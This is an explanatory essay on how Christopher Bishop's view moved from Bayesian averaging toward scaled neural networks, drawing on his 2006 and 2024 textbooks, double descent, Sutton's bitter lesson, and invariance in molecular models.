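# Christopher Bishop's changing view of Bayesian methods, inductive bias and scale

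## Who Christopher Bishop is and the case he made for Bayesian methods

Christopher Bishop is a physicist turned computer scientist at Microsoft Research. He is best known for his textbooks on machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) teaches the subject from a Bayesian viewpoint, in which a program holds probabilities about the world and revises them as data arrive. *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024), written with his son Hugh, centres on large neural networks. Between the two books, Bishop came to put much more weight on scale, meaning the amount of data, parameters and computation used in training, though he still wants physical laws built into models for science.

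Bishop earned a physics degree from Oxford in 1980 and a doctorate from Edinburgh in 1983, with a thesis on quantum field theory. He then joined the Culham Laboratory to work on nuclear fusion. He said in a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast that while there he read Geoffrey Hinton's work on training neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers. He persuaded his boss to buy him a workstation, taught himself to program and tried the networks on data from the fusion experiment. According to The Engineer's *Machine learning expert Prof Chris Bishop*, he took charge of a neurocomputing centre at AEA Technology in 1990, became a professor at Aston University in 1993 and joined Microsoft's new Cambridge laboratory in 1997. He ran that laboratory from 2015 until 2022, when he founded AI for Science, a Microsoft group that applies machine learning to the natural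 sciences. In December 2024, Microsoft's page for Bishop and Strickland's podcast *NeurIPS 2024* still listed him as the group's director. His current staff page, Microsoft Research's *Christopher Bishop*, lists him as a Technical Fellow and the group's founder.

### Ten points from a sine curve

The argument of the 2006 book starts from a toy problem in its opening chapter, *Introduction*. Bishop takes ten values of x, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, computes sin(2πx) at each one and adds a little random noise. The learner sees only the ten noisy points and has to predict the value t that goes with some new x. For a model Bishop uses a polynomial:

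y(x, w) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_M x^M

Here w is the list of coefficients, which are the model's parameters, and M is the order of the polynomial. Fitting the model means finding the w that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points.

A straight line can't follow the wave, but a third-order curve follows it well. A ninth-order curve has ten coefficients, one for each point, so it can pass exactly through all ten and reduce the training error to zero, but it swings wildly between them. Bishop then generates 100 new points in the same way and computes the error on those. It is low for orders 3 to 8 and rises sharply at order 9. This is overfitting, where the curve has fitted the noise in the training data and its predictions on new data get worse.

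Bishop points out that this seems puzzling, because every third-order polynomial is also a ninth-order one with the higher coefficients set to zero, and the sine function itself expands into a series with terms of ever higher order. Extra flexibility should therefore help, but the coefficients show why it doesn't. In the third-order fit, none is larger than about 25 in magnitude. In the ninth-order fit, one is below minus a million and the next is above plus a million. These enormous terms cancel at the ten training points but not between them.

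Increasing the data to 15 points makes the ninth-order fit less wild, and with 100 points it stays close to the sine. Some practitioners therefore advise having at least five or ten data points for every parameter. Bishop finds this unsatisfying because he thinks a model's complexity should depend on the complexity of the problem, not on the amount of data collected. Much of his case for Bayesian methods is based on this objection.

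The usual remedy is to penalize large coefficients. Bishop adds the term (λ/2)(w₀² + w₁² + … + w₉²) to the error, where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A very small λ is enough. When ln λ = −18, which makes λ about 0.000000015, the ninth-order curve is close to the true sine.

| Coefficient | No penalty | ln λ = −18 | ln λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 232.37 | 4.74 | −0.05 |
| w₃ | 48,568.31 | −31.97 | −0.05 |
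| w₆ | −1,061,800.52 | 41.32 | −0.01 |
| w₇ | 1,042,400.18 | −45.95 | −0.00 |
| w₉ | 125,201.43 | 72.68 | 0.01 |

At ln λ = 0 the penalty is too strong, so the coefficients nearly vanish and the fit is poor again. Someone therefore has to choose λ. The simple way is to hold back part of the data, try several values and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part, but with only ten data points there are none to spare.

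### From the penalty to the posterior

Bishop then derives the same penalty from probability theory. He begins with a prior, the probabilities given to the possible parameter values before anyone sees the data. In this example it is a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on zero, so that large coefficients are improbable from the start. Next comes the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data D for a given setting of w. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities of the parameter values after seeing the data:

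posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

If the noise is also Gaussian, the w with the highest posterior probability is the one that minimizes the penalized error, so adding the penalty amounts to assuming a prior. The constant λ equals α/β, where α measures how tightly the prior clusters around zero and β measures how small the noise is.

One could stop there, and many people do. In *Introduction*, however, Bishop points out that the most probable w is still a point estimate, a single best setting used in place of the whole posterior, and that this "does not yet amount to a Bayesian treatment". Other settings may be nearly as probable and predict something quite different. A full treatment uses all of them:

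p(t | x, D) = ∫ p(t | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The prediction for t at the new x is an average of the predictions from every possible setting of the parameters, each weighted by that setting's posterior probability. This averaging is called marginalization, and Bishop treats it as central to Bayesian methods.

For the polynomial, the integral can be solved exactly. The prediction at each x is a Gaussian, which gives a curve with error bars. Its variance comes partly from the noise, which is the same everywhere, and partly from uncertainty about w, which changes with x. The posterior is also Gaussian, so its peak and average coincide, and the averaged curve is the same as the penalized fit for the same α and β. In the sine example, then, the prior removes the wild swings and marginalization adds only the error bars.

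A second example, with a coin, works the other way round. Bishop supposes that a coin lands heads three times in three tosses. Maximum likelihood, the rule of choosing whatever value makes the observed data most probable, puts the probability of heads at 3/3 = 1 and so predicts heads for ever. He calls this an extreme case of overfitting. For the Bayesian version he uses a prior with two constants, a and b, which behave like imagined heads and tails from before the experiment. After m real heads and l real tails,

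p(next toss is heads | D) = (m + a) / (m + a + l + b)

A uniform prior, under which every degree of bias in the coin is equally likely before any tosses, has a = b = 1. After three heads and no tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is then (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 4/5.

With a uniform prior, the most probable value of μ, the coin's probability of heads, is still 1 after three heads, because the posterior is proportional to μ³. The estimate falls to 4/5 only when we average over all values of μ. The choice of prior also affects the answer. Someone who imagines ten earlier heads and ten earlier tails gets 13/23, or about 0.57, from the same three tosses. As real tosses accumulate, the imagined ones count for less, and the Bayesian and maximum-likelihood answers converge.

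### Error bars, model choice and very large models

Bishop had been making this case for a decade before the book came out. In *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks* (1995), a technical report from his years at Aston, he presents ordinary network training as one approximation to a full Bayesian calculation and lists what the full calculation would add.

Error bars are among the first advantages Bishop lists for Bayesian methods. He trains a small network on 30 points from another noisy sine curve and plots its prediction with a band of uncertainty that widens where there are fewer points. In classification, where the output is a category, the Bayesian approach can also avoid the overconfident answers that conventional networks tend to give in regions with few examples.

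He also wanted to choose between models without setting data aside. He could do this by comparing their evidence, which is the probability a model gives to the observed data after averaging over its parameters. Bishop pictures three models of increasing flexibility. Each has a total probability of one to distribute over all the data sets it could produce. The rigid model puts most of its probability on a few simple data sets, while the most flexible one spreads it over a great many. A moderately complicated data set is then most probable under the middle model, because the rigid model can hardly produce it and the flexible model gives it only a small probability. The evidence therefore accounts for complexity without a separate penalty term.

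The alternative is cross-validation, which splits the data into groups, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each group. In the 2006 book Bishop objects that this multiplies the number of training runs, and that the total can grow exponentially with the number of constants like λ. Three constants with ten candidate values each give 1,000 combinations, each of which needs a training run for every split.

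Bishop's boldest claim, made in *Introduction*, is that from a Bayesian perspective there is "no difficulty" in using a model with far more parameters than data points, because the effective number of parameters adjusts to the size of the data set. The 1995 report contains a version of the same idea, which Bishop credits to Radford Neal. Neal let the number of units in a network's hidden layer go to infinity and showed that, with suitably scaled priors, the functions the network represents remain well behaved. Problems such as reading handwriting involve many complications, and Bishop saw no reason to expect a network with a few hidden units to solve them. His writing therefore contained an argument for very large networks as early as 1995, but it applied only if the Bayesian analysis was carried out without approximation.

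Bishop also defended Bayesian methods on principle. He cites a 1946 result by Richard Cox, which shows that anyone who puts numbers on degrees of belief and accepts a few axioms that look like common sense ends up with the ordinary rules of probability. On this view, Bayesian inference is consistent reasoning under uncertainty. But Cox's result does not determine which prior to use, and it gives no guarantee for calculations that only approximate those rules. Most of the practical difficulties come from choosing the prior and from approximation.

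### What Bishop conceded

In his 2006 book, Bishop reports the common criticism that people often choose priors for mathematical convenience rather than because they believe them. He does this in his own examples, choosing a Gaussian prior "for simplicity" and the coin's prior partly because it keeps the algebra easy. He also warns that a bad prior can give "poor results with high confidence", so he keeps cross-validation as a useful check.

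The integrals were the larger obstacle. One can solve them exactly for a polynomial, but not for a neural network, which may have thousands of weights, as its parameters are called. Evaluating them on a grid is impractical too, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights. One approximation, which Bishop described in 1995, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, although a network's posterior usually has many peaks. Another is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws weights at random in proportion to their posterior probability and averages over the draws. By 2006 he considered sampling flexible but computationally demanding, and said that people had used it mainly on small problems. He was more hopeful about faster methods, such as variational Bayes and expectation propagation, which replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution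 close to it. In the preface he credited them with making Bayesian methods much more practical as those methods moved from a "specialist niche" into the mainstream.

Choosing models by their evidence also had weaknesses. Two earlier researchers, David MacKay and Hans Henrik Thodberg, had found that networks with higher evidence tended to make smaller errors on new data, but Bishop calls the correlation "far from perfect". One reason is that the evidence for a network is hard to compute accurately. Another is that the method ranks only the models somebody thought to include, and if all of them suit the problem badly, the ranking may be misleading. The method promised to make held-out data unnecessary, but doing without it was less safe in practice than in theory, because held-out data would show that all the models were bad.

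### TrueSkill and model-based machine learning

The approach did have a large commercial success in TrueSkill, which Microsoft introduced on Xbox Live in 2005 to rate players and match them with opponents of similar ability. Bishop explains how it works in *Model-based machine learning* (2013). Each player's skill has a Gaussian distribution, with a mean for the best guess and a variance for the uncertainty. The model assumes that a player's performance in a game is their skill plus some random variation, and that the better performance wins. After each game, the system updates both players' distributions by Bayes' theorem, using expectation propagation to keep them Gaussian, and the updated distributions become the priors for the next game. Elo, the rating system used in chess, stores a single number for each player, and its users usually treat a rating as provisional for the first 20 games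 or so. TrueSkill quantifies the uncertainty from the start, and it can also infer individual skills from team games.

Bishop told The Engineer in an interview in about 2011 that TrueSkill could rate a player accurately after five games, against 50 under the old system. The figures are his own, but the 2013 paper includes a plot for two players in which TrueSkill ratings settle much faster than Elo ratings. Rating players was also close to an ideal case for Bayesian methods. Each new player brings very few results, the assumptions about how games are won are simple and plausible, and the integrals have good approximations. We can therefore learn little from TrueSkill's success about whether averaging helps in a network with millions of weights.

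Bishop wrote in 2013 that Bayesian methods are most powerful when data are limited. He did not think the growth in data would make them obsolete, because he judged the size of a data set relative to the model. Ten or twenty points may be plenty for fitting a straight line. A million labelled photographs need far more storage but may cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of object, size, orientation, colour and lighting. He called such data sets computationally large but statistically small, and thought many of the new applications involved them.

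The same paper sets out a programme he called model-based machine learning. A practitioner would write down the assumptions that suit the problem as a probabilistic model, rather than choose from hundreds of existing algorithms, and software would generate the learning code. His group built a tool for this, Infer.NET, in which TrueSkill takes about a dozen lines of code. He described it to The Engineer as "our big thing for the next five to 10 years".

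Bishop was still promoting the idea in 2018. *Model-Based Machine Learning*, the abstract for a keynote he gave that year, stresses "the fundamental role played by prior knowledge in all machine learning applications". In a podcast interview with Microsoft Research that November, he called Bayes' theorem, together with the use of probabilities to quantify uncertainty, "the bedrock of machine learning". He also drew on the No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded from it that a machine always needs assumptions as well as data to learn.

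Inductive bias is the general name for the assumptions that, together with the data, let a model generalize to new cases. A prior is one form, and the decision to fit a polynomial is another.

In the same interview, Bishop said that strong assumptions let a machine learn much more from the same data if they are right, but can make it confidently wrong if they are not. He also read the theorem with some caution, because the problems people actually meet are not a random sample of all possible problems. He acknowledged that deep neural networks, which have many layers, might prove "really quite generic and broadly applicable".

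## Why he came to favour large networks over Bayesian averaging

### A second edition that became another book

Bishop had long meant to update *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which came out before deep learning became dominant in the field. In Llorens and Bishop's *AI Frontiers*, a Microsoft podcast from late 2023, he recalls being at home with his family in the 2020 lockdown and needing a project. His son Hugh had just finished a computer science degree at Durham and was starting a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, so they worked on the update together. They soon decided that deep learning was too rich a subject for a few extra chapters, and began a new book.

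They worked on it for nearly two years and then largely set it aside. Hugh had taken a job at Wayve, a London company that builds self-driving systems, and his father was starting AI for Science. They returned to it after ChatGPT's sudden fame and spent the next year finishing it in time for the 2023 NeurIPS conference.

Microsoft's website describes Bishop's 2006 book as the first machine learning textbook to emphasize "a modern Bayesian perspective". *Deep Learning* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024) is "almost entirely non-Bayesian", according to its preface, which presents it as a companion to the 2006 book and a successor to Bishop's 1995 textbook on neural networks. Bishop and Bishop wanted to keep only the foundations that deep learning needs. They don't call the Bayesian material mistaken, and they write that many of the topics they left out are still interesting.

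### What they dropped, kept and added

The 2006 book has 14 chapters. Bishop and Bishop have 20 shorter ones. The page counts below include the exercises.

| Subject | 2006 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Chapters 3–4, 88 pages | Chapters 4–5, 60 pages |
| Neural networks and how to train them | Chapter 5, 66 pages | Chapters 6–10, 154 pages |
| Kernel methods, including Gaussian processes | Chapters 6–7, 68 pages | No chapter |
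| Graphical models and sequences | Chapters 8 and 13, 112 pages | Chapter 11, 32 pages |
| Variational Bayes and expectation propagation | Chapter 10, 62 pages | No chapter |
| Sampling | Chapter 11, 36 pages | Chapter 14, 30 pages |
| Latent variables | Chapters 9 and 12, 84 pages | Chapters 15–16, 74 pages |
| Transformers and graph networks | None | Chapters 12–13, 72 pages |
| Networks that generate data, including diffusion models | None | Chapters 17–20, 76 pages |

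Kernel methods, which predict by measuring how similar a new input is to the training examples, are the largest subject left without a chapter. They include Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions instead of on weights. Expectation propagation, the method used in TrueSkill, has no section in the new book. The new book also drops Bayesian linear regression, the use of evidence to set constants like λ, and Bayesian neural networks, to which Bishop had given only about seven pages in 2006.

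Coverage of convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image, grew from two pages to a 38-page chapter. The longest of the entirely new chapters covers transformers, the design behind large language models. Other new chapters cover graph networks, which work on data made of linked parts, such as the atoms of a molecule, and diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps.

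Probability theory still comes early in the 2024 book, in Chapters 2 and 3. The graphical models chapter keeps the diagrams that show which variables depend on which, but omits most of the algorithms for calculating with them. In 2006 Bishop used variational methods to approximate the posterior over a model's parameters as well as over latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as the group a data point belongs to. The 2024 book uses the same mathematics in its chapters on latent variables, autoencoders and diffusion models, but mostly to average over the latent variables, while the weights usually get a single best value.

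### Hinton's persistence and the pull of scale

Bishop told Llorens that machine learning had been through three eras. The first centred on neural networks. In the second, neural networks went on the "back burner" while Gaussian processes, graphical models, support vector machines and other ideas multiplied. In the third, the field has narrowed again to deep neural networks, although the number of designs and papers has grown rapidly. The 2006 book, with its long chapters on kernels and graphical models, belongs to the second era.

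Bishop and Bishop explain that networks looked unpromising around 2000 because usually only the last two layers of weights in a many-layered network learned anything useful, so people had to design the input features by hand. From about 2012, better training methods, large data sets and graphics processors removed that limit. Networks had a few hundred or a few thousand parameters in the 1980s, and the largest had about a trillion by the time the Bishops were writing.

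Bishop gave his reasons in *Prof. Chris Bishop's NEW Deep Learning Textbook!*, a Machine Learning Street Talk interview published in April 2024. He still regarded probability as the natural foundation of the subject and found Bayesian methods elegant, but said that in practice the need to scale pushes people towards point estimates found by stochastic gradient descent. This method measures the error on a small random batch of examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The work in each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Bishop said Geoffrey Hinton had been right to persist with neural networks while others were drawn to Bayesian methods. He pointed out that most of the ideas date from the late 1980s, and that the advances came because networks kept improving with more data and computing power.

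GPT-4, which he tried while it was still secret, also made a strong impression on him. He told Llorens that he first suspected a parlour trick, but kept going back to check and came to think he had met the first hints of real machine intelligence. He also said that new abilities appear with each tenfold increase in scale, which he would not have seen in a small network, however good its error bars.

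### The fixed computing budget

The 2024 book still contains the Bayesian argument, in a section of about four pages. Bishop and Bishop work through the example of a coin that lands heads three times, derive the penalty on large coefficients from a Gaussian prior, and write out the integral over all parameter values. They repeat that overfitting comes from maximum likelihood and doesn't arise when one marginalizes. The "major drawback" they give is that even simple approximations to the integral are typically infeasible for modern networks, which have millions or billions of parameters.

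They conclude that when computation is limited and training data are plentiful, it will often be better to fit a large network by maximum likelihood, usually with a penalty or other regularization, than to give a much smaller model a Bayesian treatment. They cite no experiment for this. The argument depends on both conditions, and because it assumes ample data, it doesn't contradict what Bishop wrote in 2013 about Bayesian methods being most powerful when data are limited.

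To see how large the cost can be, take the Gaussian approximation from Bishop's 1995 report. One first trains the network in the ordinary way to find w_MP, the most probable weights. Near that point one replaces the error E, which includes the penalty, with a quadratic bowl:

E(w) ≈ E(w_MP) + ½ (w − w_MP)ᵀ A (w − w_MP)

Here A is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. A steep direction is one where the data have pinned the weights down. One then assumes that the network's output changes roughly linearly as the weights move within the plausible region, and writes g for the list of slopes, one per weight. The variance of the prediction comes out as

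σ² = 1/β + gᵀ A⁻¹ g

The first term is the noise in the data and the second is the uncertainty about the weights.

The problem is the size of A, which has a row and a column for every weight, and so W² entries for a network with W weights. For a network with 1,000 weights, that is a million entries, which are easy to store. For a network with a trillion weights, it is 10²⁴. At two bytes per number, the trillion weights take up two terabytes, and the full matrix takes up a trillion times as much, or about half that if one uses its symmetry. Inverting it by standard methods takes roughly W³ operations, or 10³⁶ for this network. The largest training runs on a chart in the 2024 book used about 10²⁴ operations.

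A Bayesian treatment doesn't require the full matrix. One shortcut, which Bishop had already covered in 2006, keeps only the diagonal, so a trillion weights need only a trillion extra numbers. But the diagonal leaves out how the uncertainty in one weight depends on the others. Sampling avoids the matrix altogether, but each sample is a complete set of weights, so 20 samples mean storing 20 networks and running all of them for every prediction. The extra computation and storage therefore range from moderate to impractically large, depending on how much of the posterior one wants to keep. Whatever the amount, those resources could have gone into a bigger network or a longer training run.

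Scale also changed Bishop's view of cross-validation. Bishop and Bishop repeat his 2006 complaint that it takes too many training runs, but they now conclude that people who train very large models can't try many settings and so rely on rules of thumb and experience with smaller models.

### Cheaper ways to average

Averaging comes back later in the 2024 book, in the chapter on regularization, as a practical trick. Suppose someone trains M networks on the same problem and averages their outputs. If the errors have zero mean and are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of the group is

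E_group = E_average / M

so ten networks would have a tenth of the error of a typical member. Bishop and Bishop warn that real networks tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the gain much smaller. The group can't do worse than its average member, but it costs M times as much to train and to run. This leaves the budget argument as an empirical question. Ten networks beat one network with ten times the training budget only if their errors are different enough.

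Dropout gives some of the benefit without the separate training runs. For each training example, the procedure switches off a random selection of the network's units, often half of the hidden ones, and updates the rest. A network with 100 units that can be switched off has 2¹⁰⁰ possible thinned versions, or about 10³⁰, all sharing the same weights. After training, one can use the full network with its weights scaled down, or average the predictions of 10 or 20 random thinned versions. Bishop and Bishop describe dropout as an approximation to Bayesian model averaging in which every version counts equally, whereas exact Bayesian averaging would weight each by its posterior probability. The approximation is rough, but it requires little enough computation to be practical.

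### Double descent

The budget argument would fail if large networks overfitted as badly as the ninth-order polynomial. The 2024 book keeps the sine example in its opening chapter, but Chapter 9 describes networks that break the traditional rule that a model must have few parameters compared with its data.

Bishop and Bishop reproduce a plot by Nakkiran and colleagues for ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. The researchers added parameters by widening the layers step by step, and measured the error at each width. The error on the training images fell steadily to zero. The error on new images fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent, and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training example.

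The ninth-order polynomial is exactly at that threshold. Only one such curve passes through all ten points, so an exact fit must use that curve, however wildly it swings. A polynomial with 20 coefficients could pass through the same points in infinitely many ways, some wild and some fairly smooth. The data alone then no longer determine the curve, and the result depends on what else influences the choice. Bishop's 2006 example stopped at order 9, so it did not include this case.

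Double descent depends on more than the number of parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues define a model's effective complexity as the size of the largest training set on which it can reach zero training error. Longer training or a weaker penalty on the weights raises this complexity, and double descent can appear as either one changes. Increasing a transformer's training set from 4,000 to 18,000 examples reduced the error on new data for most model sizes but even increased it for some in the middle. The model size needed to fit the training set had risen to the size of those models.

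Training very large models finds good settings of the weights among all those that fit the data. Bishop and Bishop write only that this "seems to be a property of stochastic gradient descent", whose built-in biases lead it to good solutions. In the 2024 Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Bishop treated the reason as an open question. Many settings give zero training error, some generalize better than others, and knowing how a network is built does not explain why training finds the good ones.

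In 1995 and 2006, Bishop defended models with more parameters than data points, but only if one averaged over the parameters. Double descent showed that large networks could generalize well without this averaging. One could therefore accept his early case for large models without the Bayesian calculation he had used to justify it.

### The Bayesian reply

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a professor at New York University, thinks the success of large networks fits the Bayesian view well. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that a model's complexity depends on which functions it can represent and how strongly it is biased towards some of them, and that counting parameters is a bad way to measure it. A model can allow for very complicated functions and still be biased towards simple ones, as a prior is. He likes to show students a plot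 of airline passenger numbers and ask them to choose between a straight line, a slightly more flexible curve and a model with 10,000 parameters. Almost all of them choose one of the two smaller models, and he then tries to persuade them to use the largest.

Wilson, like Bishop in 2006, objects to choosing a simpler model just because there are few data points, since having less data doesn't make the process that produced it any simpler. Wilson also points out that statisticians were using Gaussian processes, some of which correspond to infinitely large networks, well before deep learning became popular.

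He disagrees with Bishop and Bishop about the cause of good generalization. He considers the biases of stochastic gradient descent important but "significantly overstated", and gives more weight to scale itself. He says larger networks tend to settle on solutions that are easier to compress and flatter, meaning that the error rises little when the weights shift. But he admits that nobody has a rigorous account of why scale has this effect. His view explains double descent better than the older rule about counting parameters, but it leaves much the same gap as Bishop's.

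None of this yet shows that averaging is necessary, because a network trained to a single point estimate can also favour simple solutions. The case for averaging also depends on the claim in Wilson's tutorial slides, *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction*, that a neural network can represent many complementary explanations of the same data. If those explanations disagree about new cases, a point estimate follows only one of them. Wilson also reports that Bayesian networks had recently been giving better practical results than ordinary training without much overhead. If the same held for a network with a trillion weights, the budget argument would be much weaker, but results from smaller networks can't show whether it would hold.

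### Whether ample data make averaging unnecessary

Bishop's 1995 formula appears to support his later view. As the amount of data grows without limit, the term for uncertainty about the weights, gᵀA⁻¹g, goes to zero. Each new example adds to the error function and makes it curve more steeply around its minimum, so the range of plausible weights shrinks until a point estimate is as good as the full Bayesian average.

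This holds for directions in which the data constrain the weights. A very large network may have many other directions, along which the weights can move without changing the fit to any training example. More examples of the same kind add no curvature there. The only curvature comes from the prior and equals α, so a slope of size g along such a direction adds g²/α to the variance however many examples there are.

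Often this is harmless, because different weights can compute the same function. The toy network in the 1995 report has four hidden units, which can be put in any of 24 orders without changing the output. Because the units use a symmetric function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of any unit also leaves the output unchanged. Together these give 24 × 16 = 384 settings with identical predictions, so averaging over them gives the same predictions as using any one of them.

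Averaging can change the prediction considerably when the settings agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Suppose three networks classify every skin lesion in a large collection correctly, but give an unusual new lesion probabilities of cancer of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. Someone who had trained only the first would report that the lesion was almost certainly cancer. If all three networks are equally probable, the average is 0.65, which would be a good reason to order a biopsy. Fifty photographs of the unusual kind of lesion might bring the three predictions closer together, even if another 100,000 of common moles did not.

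The quantity of data matters less than whether the data cover the cases a network will be used on. For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, most requests resemble something in the training set, so putting the whole computing budget into one large network is easy to defend. A hospital with a few hundred images of a rare cancer lacks the ample data that Bishop and Bishop assume, and its doctors have more use for a reliable error bar.

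## Why he treats physics differently from language

When data are scarce, a model relies more on its assumptions, and Bishop has never thought a model could do without them. He said so to Microsoft Research in 2018 and again after he had come round to very large networks. Both times he appealed to the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996.

### What the no free lunch theorem proves

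Suppose that every input consists of three yes-or-no answers, which makes eight possible inputs, and that each input has a label of 0 or 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight. A learner is given the labels of five inputs and has to predict the other three. Eight of the 256 labellings match the five known labels, one for each combination of the other three. Whatever the learner predicts for one of the three remaining inputs, it is right under four of these labellings and wrong under four. Averaged over the eight labellings, every method therefore gets 1.5 of the three right, the same as tossing a coin.

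The learner can do better only by treating some labellings as more likely than others. Suppose it assumes that the third answer never affects the label. Only 2⁴ = 16 labellings are then possible, and four well-chosen examples settle all eight labels. If the assumption is correct, it halves the data needed. In *Keynote*, a talk for Microsoft's Research Forum, Bishop (2024) describes this as a trade-off in which strong assumptions can make up for scarce data.

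The theorem doesn't establish how strong the assumptions should be, because most of the problems it averages over look like pure noise. Bishop and Bishop point out that in practical problems, small changes in the input mostly go with small changes in the output. An algorithm with a mild preference for smooth functions might therefore do well on nearly everything people want to predict. Bishop and Bishop still expect better results from stronger assumptions that suit the particular application, but that claim needs separate evidence.

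### From hand-made features to attention

In December 2023 Bishop described the history of neural networks to Llorens as a gradual move away from built-in knowledge. When he started, about 35 years earlier, networks had one or two layers and did only the small final step of turning hand-designed features into an answer. As people learned to train larger networks, they could rely less on hand design and more on data. Most of the knowledge in a trillion-parameter transformer comes from its training data.

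Some assumptions remain, and Bishop singles out attention. For each word in a passage, a transformer scores how relevant the other words are, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from those words in proportion to those weights. The design assumes that a word's meaning depends on other words, which may be far away, and that their content shows which ones matter, but it includes no rules of grammar. In the keynote, Bishop called the assumptions in language models "very lightweight".

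### Sutton's bitter lesson

In the two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the leading reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) finds the same retreat from built-in knowledge across 70 years of AI. In chess, attempts to capture human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped in the short term, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that could use more computation. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount.

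In his 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Bishop said that adding knowledge to a model improves it at first, but that the gains from more data then overtake that improvement. He thought this applied to rules drawn from human experience, which he considered brittle, and not to the laws of physics, which he considered rigorous.

Sutton makes no such exception. He lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things people should stop building in. But he also observes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and perform much better than their predecessors. He mainly objects to "building in how we think we think", and the conservation of energy is not a theory about how people think, so he and Bishop are partly discussing different things.

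Sutton says that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it less able to exploit more computation, an argument that applies even when the knowledge is true. A network that respects a symmetry exactly could still perform worse than a plain one that runs ten times faster and so trains on ten times as many examples. Bishop seems aware of the problem, since he told Llorens that the research task is to build physical knowledge into models while keeping them computationally efficient.

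### Exact laws and scarce data

Bishop gave Llorens two reasons for treating science differently from language. The first is that physics has laws, such as the conservation of energy, that he believes hold very accurately. The rules of linguistics are people's observations about how language is structured, and neural networks are very good at extracting such structure from text. The second reason is that scientific data are limited, because they often come from simulators that need a lot of computation to solve the fundamental equations. In the keynote, he added that data also come from complex, expensive laboratory experiments. He compared this shortage of data to machine learning 10 to 20 years earlier, when data were limited everywhere.

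Bishop's argument for building in physics depends on both scarce data and exact laws. Data are also scarce for a language with few written records, but a linguist who built in strong rules might build in mistakes, because language has no exact laws. If a physical system is easy to simulate, a plain network might learn what it needs from examples. The case for built-in physics is strongest where the laws are reliable and each example takes a lot of computing to produce, as with accurate calculations on molecules.

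### One molecule, rotated

A computer stores a molecule as a list x of the coordinates of its atoms. If R is a rotation applied to every atom, all the numbers in the list change, but the energy E doesn't:

E(Rx) = E(x)

This is invariance. The forces on the atoms turn with the molecule, which is equivariance:

F(Rx) = R F(x)

If one hydrogen atom is at (0, 0, 0) and another is at (1, 0, 0), with the bond stretched beyond its natural length, a force (−f, 0, 0) pulls the second atom back towards the first. A quarter turn moves the second atom to (0, 1, 0) and changes the force to (0, −f, 0). Only the direction of the force changes, while its strength and the energy stay the same. Bishop's own example of equivariance in the keynote is a molecule's dipole moment, which he compares to a little bar magnet that rotates with the molecule.

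The rule for forces follows from the rule for energy, because force is minus the slope of the energy, F(x) = −∇E(x). Differentiating both sides of E(Rx) = E(x) gives Rᵀ∇E(Rx) = ∇E(x), and because Rᵀ undoes the rotation R, multiplying by R gives F(Rx) = R F(x). If a network's energy is exactly invariant, forces computed from its slope are therefore exactly equivariant.

Bishop told Llorens that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on its orientation, but he was careful to specify a molecule in a vacuum. In an electric field, the energy usually does depend on orientation, unless one rotates the field with the molecule. Even an exact law can therefore cause errors in a model if someone applies it to the wrong system.

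### Four ways to obtain invariance

Chapter 9 of the 2024 book gives four ways to make a network respect an invariance. The table applies them to the energy of a molecule.

| Method | For a molecule's energy | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Feed in distances between atoms instead of coordinates | May discard useful information |
| Penalty in the error function | Penalize any change in predicted energy when the molecule turns slightly | Handles only small transformations |
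| Data augmentation | Add rotated copies with the same energy | More training, and only approximate invariance |
| Network architecture | Design the layers so that rotation can't change the answer | Can make the network slower |

The distances between a molecule's atoms are enough to determine its energy, but a molecule and its mirror image have the same distances, and a protein may bind one and not the other. A model of drug binding that used only these distances would make the same prediction for both.

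Bishop already gave the same four methods in section 5.5.3 of the 2006 book, and warned that learning invariances from ordinary examples may be impractical when several hold at once, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. His opinion of pre-processing changed most. In 2006 he said it works correctly far beyond the range of transformations in the training set, though he thought good features were hard to find. Bishop and Bishop write that learned representations have superseded hand-made features, and they call building invariance into the architecture "very powerful and effective".

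Augmentation is closely related to the penalty. Todd Leen (1994), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, proved that training on transformed copies is equivalent to training on the original data with an extra penalty. For small random rotations with variance s², and a model whose predictions are right on average, the penalty is roughly s²(dy/dθ)², where dy/dθ is how fast the output y changes as the molecule turns. Adding rotated copies therefore pushes this slope towards zero without forcing it to be exactly zero.

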